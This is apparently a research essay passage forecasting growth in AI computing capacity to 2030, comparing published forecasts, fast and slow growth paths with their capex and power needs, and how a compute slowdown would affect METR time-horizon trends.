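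If better scheduling cut two-year projects by 10%, every site would open about two and a half months sooner. With new capacity growing 2.5x a year and chips available, that would raise the capacity added in a given period by about 20%. Like a uniform delay, this would be a one-off change that left the growth rate the same.

### Robots and the 2030 deadline

Robots that build factories would have a much larger effect, but only if they arrived soon. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were "not close" to doing all the work people can do. The introduction to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast episode with Binder, includes the fair criticism that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but do very little to establish how likely it is.

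Even if capable robots arrived in 2028, a leading-edge chip factory ordered then would open in 2032 or 2033 at today's lead times, and large gas turbines would also arrive in the 2030s. The best reply is that automation would shorten those lead times. Binder notes that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could reduce construction to three to six months.

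The table shows when a chip factory with a normal lead time of four and a half years would open if companies ordered it as soon as robots could do the work. It assumes that enough robots already exist.

| Robots can do the work from | Lead time unchanged | Lead time halved | Lead time cut by two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | Mid-2032 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2029 |
| Start of 2029 | Mid-2033 | Spring 2031 | Mid-2030 |

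Cutting the lead time by two thirds would be much harder for a chip factory than for a car factory, because robots would also have to speed up the production of lithography machines and their parts. Engineers would still need time to reduce defects, and a leading-edge wafer takes about three months to process. Even if robots were ready at the start of 2028, the factory would add only a few months of output before the end of 2030.

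Binder calls a few years of delay in adopting AI "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over when AI will be able to do human work. That is reasonable for a forecast covering several decades, but a delay that long would determine whether robots affect AI compute by 2030. Companies could order factories before the robots are ready, but people would then have to do most of the building.

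## What each side predicts for 2030

Robots are unlikely to add much chip supply before 2030, so forecasts for that year depend on ordinary factories, power companies and investors. Published forecasts look further apart than they are because they are forecasts of different things. Some cover a single training run or machine, others one company or the whole world, and some are estimates of what builders could achieve rather than what the forecaster expects to happen.

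### The forecasts

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch separately estimated how large a run each of four possible limits would allow. Power at a single campus allowed 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and power across a network of American sites allowed up to 2 × 10^30. Chip supply allowed 10^29 to 5 × 10^30, and training data allowed 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32. The fourth limit, the time a very large model needs for each training step, was less restrictive. Epoch left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a run requires.

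In the same analysis, Epoch estimated how much power such a run would need. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on hardware that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

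In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, Epoch AI now made the stronger claim that the largest models of 2030 would likely use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. It also thought the world's installed capacity would likely grow 2.3x a year, or 64-fold in five years. For both to be true, the largest training run's share of the world's chips would have to rise from about 2.5%, Epoch's estimate for 2025, to about 40%, unless runs also got longer.

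*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates the growth of the leading machines to June 2030, when the largest would have 20 million H100-equivalents and need 9 GW of power. That is as much computing power as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues thought companies could probably find the chips and the money, but that supplying 9 GW to one site would be much harder. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, similarly expected the largest training run of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, though they did not model in detail whether anyone could supply it.

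Fewer forecasts cover the whole world. In *Compute Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25x a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on Dean's work but assumes that a shortage of EUV machines will slow growth. It predicts that annual growth will fall from about 2.2x today to 1.25x by 2031.

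Other slow forecasts come from energy and market analysts. Enverus, an energy-analytics firm, expects the AI chips made in 2030 to draw 25 GW, up from 1.2 GW for those made in 2023. Epoch's sales data imply that the rate had reached about 8 GW a year by the third quarter of 2025, almost seven times the 2023 figure. Reaching 25 GW by 2030 would take only another threefold increase, or about 1.25x a year.

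The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centres will triple. Over five years, a tripling would mean growth of 1.25x a year. S&P Global (2026) expects revenue from AI infrastructure to reach $868 billion in 2030, with $532 billion for running models and the rest for training them. This forecast is hard to reconcile with AI capex already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, although capex also pays for buildings and power equipment.

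| Forecast | What it covers | Value for 2030 | Possible or likely? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | One training run | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Possible | Companies choose to pay for it |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | US AI data centres | About 30 GW | Possible | All US data centres grow 15% a year |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | One machine | 2 million chips, $200 billion, 9 GW | What follows if trends continue | Growth since 2019 continues |
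| Dean, April 2025 | World | 100 million H100-equivalents by end of 2027 | Likely | Supply grows 2.25x a year |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | One training run | 4–16 GW | Likely | Training compute keeps growing 4x to 5x a year |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | World | Over 100 GW | Possible | Chip production and capex keep growing |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | One training run | 1,000 times the compute of 2025 | Likely | Investors keep paying |
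| Epoch AI, September 2025 | World | Installed capacity grows 2.3x a year | Likely | More and better chips |
| OpenAI's internal forecast, from Epoch AI, May 2026 | One laboratory | "Low double-digit" GW in 2027 | Company plan | OpenAI finds the money and sites |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | World | About 370 GW by 2031 | Likely | EUV machines limit growth |
| Enverus, June 2026 | AI chips made in one year | 25 GW (range 18–35) | Likely | New machines add more than taking capacity from other chips |
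| IEA, 2026 | AI-focused data centres worldwide | Electricity use triples over the projection period | Likely | Equipment shortages limit near-term growth |
| S&P Global, May 2026 | World market | $868 billion of revenue | Likely | Companies adopt AI agents widely |

OpenAI's plan is one of the fastest in the table. If "low double-digit" means 12 GW at the end of 2027, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5x a year from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and its compute would grow faster. But OpenAI could reach that figure partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, so doing so would not show that world supply had grown as fast.

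### Two paths to 2030

The table shows how much the growth rate matters by comparing two paths for computing capacity, in millions of H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold about 20 million. The total tripled that year, so about 13.3 million of them were sold in 2025. On the fast path, annual sales keep growing 2.5x a year. On the slow path, they grow 2.5x in 2026, 2.0x in 2027, 1.6x in 2028, and 1.4x in both 2029 and 2030.

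| Year | Fast path: added | Fast path: total | Slow path: added | Slow path: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 13 | 20 |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 33 | 53 |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 67 | 120 |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 107 | 227 |
| 2029 | 521 | 866 | 149 | 376 |
| 2030 | 1,302 | about 2,200 | 209 | about 590 |

The fast path ends with almost four times as much compute as the slow path. But even the slow path multiplies total compute by 29 in five years, an average growth rate of nearly 2x a year.

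Both paths are illustrations, calculated as if no chips were retired. If every chip sold before 2026 were retired by 2030, the slow path's total would be about 3% lower and the fast path's 1% lower.

The cost follows from the same figures, starting from roughly $1 trillion of AI capex in 2026:

capex in 2030 = $1 trillion × growth of new capacity since 2026 ÷ growth of price-performance since 2026

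On the fast path, new capacity grows 39-fold in those four years. If price-performance improves 1.3x to 1.4x a year, each dollar buys 2.9 to 3.8 times as much by 2030, so capex must reach $10–14 trillion. On the slow path, new capacity grows 6.3-fold, and capex needs to reach only $1.6–2.2 trillion.

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the fast path would take roughly 9% to 13% of today's output and the slow path 1.5% to 2%. Britain's railway investment peaked briefly at nearly 7% of its GDP. If price-performance instead kept improving 49% a year, as it has since 2023, the fast path would cost about $8 trillion in 2030, which is also the figure Aschenbrenner forecast.

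The slow path would be much easier to pay for. Spending would need to grow only 1.13x to 1.22x a year after 2026, slightly less than the hyperscalers' cash flow has been growing. Investors would need to believe only that the largest technology companies will keep reinvesting what they earn, not that AI will transform the economy.

Even the 2.3x annual growth that Epoch called likely in 2025 now looks expensive. At that rate, installed capacity would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents to about 1.3 billion in 2030, and that year's additions would cost $6–8 trillion. The cost is so high partly because the industry grew faster than expected in 2025, so the same growth rate now starts from a larger base.

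Power and chipmaking equipment are also problems for the fast path. All the AI chips sold through 2025 would draw about 30 GW, or 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If new chips keep improving in efficiency by 1.34x to 1.4x a year, the fast path needs roughly 810 to 960 GW by the end of 2030, and the slow path needs 290 to 330 GW. For comparison, Epoch AI put the capacity of all American power plants at around 1,200 GW.

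Europe 2031 calculates, from an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, that the world's EUV machines, numbering about 700 in 2031, could in theory make 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 to 2031 if they made nothing else. The fast path would use nearly all of that, or more, by 2030, leaving no EUV capacity for phones, ordinary computers or anything else. Builders could stay on the fast path only if ASML delivered far more machines, or if compute per watt improved much faster than it has so far.

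The slow path is close to the forecasts that assume an EUV shortage. A draft of the same page gives 300 GW for 2030, a figure Europe 2031 took from newer work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The AI chips added on the slow path in 2030 would draw about 23 to 29 GW before cooling and other overheads, within Enverus's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both forecasts depend on similar assumptions about EUV machines.

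They differ on how much of that capacity AI will take. Enverus estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of the world's EUV work in 2025 and will use about 30% in 2030. Europe 2031 calculates that a 50% share would give 390 to 430 GW. At 30%, the same machines would give about 230 to 260 GW. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of TSMC's N3 output in 2027, which makes 30% of all EUV work look low, although memory makers and other chip factories use EUV machines too. If AI companies can keep outbidding phone and computer makers, growth could stay well above the slow path for some years without reaching the fast one.

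Several of the "possible" forecasts could come true on either path. Epoch estimated in 2024 that 100 million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 would need about 22 million. That is less than 4% of the slow path's total in 2030. A 9 GW machine would use about 3% of the slow path's power. Someone can therefore expect training runs this large and still agree with the sceptics about the growth of world capacity.

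### How the older forecasts have done

Forecasts for 2030 can't be checked yet, but several came with growth rates or values for earlier dates.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Data to late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Largest machine in June 2026: 500,000 H100-equivalents, 600 MW | Prometheus: about 760,000 and 0.8 GW | Too low |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Largest machine in June 2027: 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | Colossus 2 in November 2026: 1.48 million and 1.5–1.7 GW | Passed at least seven months early |
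| Dean | World compute grows 2.25x a year | 3x in 2025, 2.6x in the year to mid-2026 | Too low |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Installed capacity grows 2.3x a year | The same | Too low |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | About 30 GW of US AI capacity in 2030 | About 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, mostly in the US | Probably passed in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Training compute can keep growing 4x a year | Largest known run: 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 | On trend to mid-2025, unclear since |
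| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Hyperscaler capex overtakes operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 | It did, by about $32 billion | Correct |

Nearly all the errors about hardware were underestimates. Computing capacity at the leading sites grew faster than expected mainly because the sites were bigger, since their efficiency improved at almost exactly the rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had measured. Colossus 2 has about 1.25 GW of IT power, which implies roughly $37 billion of computing hardware at Epoch's typical cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had projected $25 billion for the largest machine in June 2027.

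Chip production shows the same pattern. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the industry would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030. By the third quarter of 2025, suppliers were already selling chips at a rate of about 11 million a year, well above the bottom of that range. The figures are not fully comparable, because the estimate starts from Nvidia's production alone.

Epoch's figure of 30 GW for the United States was too low because Epoch assumed that all American data centres would grow to 90 GW by 2030, in line with utilities' plans, and then subtracted 60 GW for ordinary computing. Epoch itself called such projections conservative. It has since estimated that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. If AI power was divided in about the same way, the country had over 20 GW by the end of 2025 and would have passed 30 GW during 2026.

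The forecast for training runs is harder to score because companies have published little about their runs since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. It used about 25 times the compute of GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, so growth over that period was almost exactly 4x a year. Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the run size judged feasible in 2024, would now take growth of about 3x a year from Grok 4, which is below the historical rate.

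Spending has stayed closer to expectations. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection.

These results favour the people who expected fast growth, but only for the first year or two of each forecast. A forecast growth rate that was too low for 2026 could still be too high for the whole period to 2030, especially if suppliers used up spare capacity in the early years. The forecasts that assume an EUV shortage were made in 2026 and place most of the slowdown later, so they are almost untested. The one older forecast of slower growth, Epoch's argument from lead times, was wrong for OpenAI in the forecast's first full year.

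### How much a slowdown would delay AI progress

Compute matters to forecasters mainly because AI models have improved as developers used more of it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay that improvement. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

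The calculation rests on a short chain of assumptions. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute and on the quality of the training methods, which determines how much each unit of compute achieves. Researchers improve those methods by running experiments, and experiments also need compute. A slowdown in compute therefore reduces both sources of progress. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute have each grown at a steady rate, which in this model implies a simple rule:

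future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of compute)

Growth here means the number of doublings per year. If compute slowed from quadrupling every year (two doublings) to doubling every year (one), the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model by comparing AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in time horizon, and they did. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within each set of results, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. But the test covered only two families, and the gains levelled off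 slightly for the largest models.

The researchers then applied the rule to OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth continues at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. On that projection, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. The second delay is longer because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after growth slows.

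The slow path in the table would have a milder effect. OpenAI's compute and METR's time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so the rule implies that time horizons double roughly once for each doubling of research compute. If laboratories' research compute grew in proportion to the world total, time horizons would double about once a year on average through 2030, slowing to about once every 19 months by the end of that period.

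The mechanism is more useful than the estimated dates. OpenAI has raised its spending plans since 2025, so the slowdown might start later than projected. METR's newer measurements also show time horizons doubling in less than seven months. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

The assumption most open to dispute is that better methods are limited by compute for experiments rather than by the number of researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model, a compute slowdown matters less if the research workforce keeps growing at its old rate. AI could supply much of that workforce. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. If such agents find better methods without many more experiments, progress could continue or speed up while hardware growth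 slows. However, the agents run on the same scarce chips, and easier coding does little for an experiment that needs 10,000 chips for a week.

### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

The two paths are identical in 2026 and differ by 25% in 2027. That difference is too small to tell us much about which side is right, because Epoch's sales estimates are uncertain and sensitive to the timing of new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin. By 2028 the gap is about twofold.

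| Measure | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents added in 2027 | 83 million | 67 million |
| H100-equivalents added in 2028 | 208 million | 107 million |
| AI capex in 2027 | $1.8–1.9 trillion | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
| AI capex in 2028 | $3.2–3.7 trillion | $1.6–1.9 trillion |
| Power needed for chips added in 2028 | 114–130 GW | 58–67 GW |

Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, expected no clear new record until the second half of 2027, so the size of the largest data centre will be a poor guide to world supply for much of that year. Meta's Hyperion site is a better test. If it has 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, as planned, it will exceed the 3 million that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected for mid-2028.

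Orders placed in 2027 will be a better guide to 2030 than deliveries that year. For the fast forecasts to hold, ASML must plan to make far more machines for 2029 and 2030 than its current growth of about 30% a year would give, and memory makers must fill their new clean rooms as soon as they open. If both happen and customers pay deposits, the slow forecasts will look too low before any of the new capacity is running. If chipmakers have the money and customers but still can't get machines, the case for a physical limit will be much stronger.

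Slower growth would not by itself prove that such a limit exists. *AI in 2030* also lists tight regulation and a change in investors' mood as possible causes, separate from shortages of chips or energy. Prices can help distinguish these causes. When factories can't keep up with demand, chip rents and memory prices rise, delivery times get longer, and customers go without. Epoch AI expected such a shortage to make the best models more expensive and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. When demand is weak, chip rents fall faster than the arrival of better chips would explain, servers stand idle, and customers cancel orders.

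Weak demand would count against the optimists, because their argument depends on AI continuing to earn high returns. It would support the view that money runs out, as it did for railways and telecoms, but it would not show how fast factories could have expanded with more customers. If finance ran short while rents stayed high, customers would still want the capacity and suppliers might be able to build it, but lenders would doubt that the income would last.

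Regulation can slow growth even when customers, money and equipment are available, as with the pause on grid connections in Texas. Such a limit would show up as a gap between regions, as chips went to places that still issued permits. If a laboratory paused training for safety reasons, its chips could still serve customers, and its orders might not fall. If many laboratories paused for long enough to cancel orders, world capacity would grow more slowly, and chip factories would have idle capacity instead of a backlog.

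Likewise, continued fast growth would not by itself show that high returns caused it. Governments might guarantee AI companies' debts or order power plants built, as the American government guaranteed payment for wartime aircraft. Compute could then keep growing 2.5x a year even though private returns would not have paid for it.

A real physical shortage could also end. The IEA thinks equipment shortages make very fast growth less likely in the near term, but that investment in energy equipment and chipmaking could allow more growth after 2030. In that case, the sceptics would be right about computing capacity in 2030 but would have mistaken a temporary limit for a permanent one.
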